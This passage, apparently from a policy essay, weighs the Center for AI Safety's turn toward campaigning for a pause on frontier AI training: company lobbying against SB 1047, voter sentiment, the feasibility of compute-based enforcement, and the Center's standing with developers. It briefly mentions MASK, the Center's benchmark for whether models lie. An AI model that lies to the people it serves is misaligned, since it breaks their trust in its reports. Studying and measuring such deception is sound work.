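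Hendrycks said he used to favor narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention." The fate of SB 1047 supports his view, since OpenAI and Google opposed the bill about a year after their leaders had signed the Center's warning about extinction. But California and New York eventually passed narrow rules, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the companies helped to weaken regulation more than they stopped it.

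Companies that can defeat a modest bill might be expected to defeat a drastic one more easily, but Hendrycks argues that the politics have changed. He said the November midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly. Few voters follow disputes over audit requirements, so lobbyists dominate them, but anyone can have an opinion about whether to stop. This is plausible, but a majority that supports a pause in a poll may like it less if it comes with a falling stock market.

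Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs the brain-implant company Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state." Whether he is right depends mainly on how long the ban lasts. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in SB 1047, would keep about 32,000 chips busy for three months. Inspectors could find a project of that size from its power supply and chip purchases, without watching ordinary people.

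But if better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds every year, after four years the same model would need about 400 chips, which could fit in one room of an office building. Regulators would have to lower the threshold and search many more places, or accept that the ban no longer worked. Hodak's objection is weak against a pause of a year or two but much stronger against an indefinite one, unless researchers use the time to learn how to control the banned systems.

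A pause in one country also leaves the others free to continue. If the United States paused and China did not, the United States would give up the competitiveness that Hendrycks's 2025 strategy called for. A joint pause would need the kind of inspections that he and Khoja thought states would accept only under pressure. The chip tracking in the 2025 strategy would help enforce either kind of pause.

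### What confrontation costs

The 2023 sentence was vague enough for the heads of AI companies to sign, while the 2026 signers made accusations that readers can check against a company's record. The 2026 names listed on the first day did not include Hinton, Bengio or the head of any of the largest developers. They included about a dozen mathematicians and somewhat fewer academic computer scientists. Some people supported the Center both times, including David Krueger, who had the idea for the 2023 sentence. Gary Marcus, who did not sign in 2023, signed in 2026.

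The Center's original plan depended on goodwill from the people it is now criticizing. Developers and government testers had to choose to use its benchmarks, and researchers had to see it as a colleague. In 2022, Hendrycks and Woodside advised safety advocates to keep contributing more than they complained. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, and students who take the Center's courses might well hope to work there. An essay that describes part of the company's staff as an insider threat will not make its researchers more receptive to the Center's next paper.

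Campaigning may also reduce access to companies' records. OpenAI let outsiders study its records after the Hugging Face attack, but a company is unlikely to do the same for an organization that campaigns against it. Other groups, such as METR, can still do this work, so the loss to the field may be small as long as they stay out of campaigns.

On the other hand, good relations had achieved little, as the fight over SB 1047 showed, and an organization that needs a company's cooperation is slow to criticize it. Hendrycks lost whatever influence he had inside xAI and Scale AI when he gave up his advisory roles, but people now have less reason to suspect a conflict of interest when he criticizes their competitors.

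The greatest risk is to the Center's reputation for testing models fairly. Claude did better than Grok in the first results from MASK, the Center's test of lying, while Hendrycks was advising xAI, which is good evidence that his affiliations did not bias the test. If a future benchmark from the Center ranks Claude near the bottom, Anthropic's supporters will suspect that the campaign biased it. The Center can answer them only by publishing enough of the questions and scoring code for others to rerun the test.
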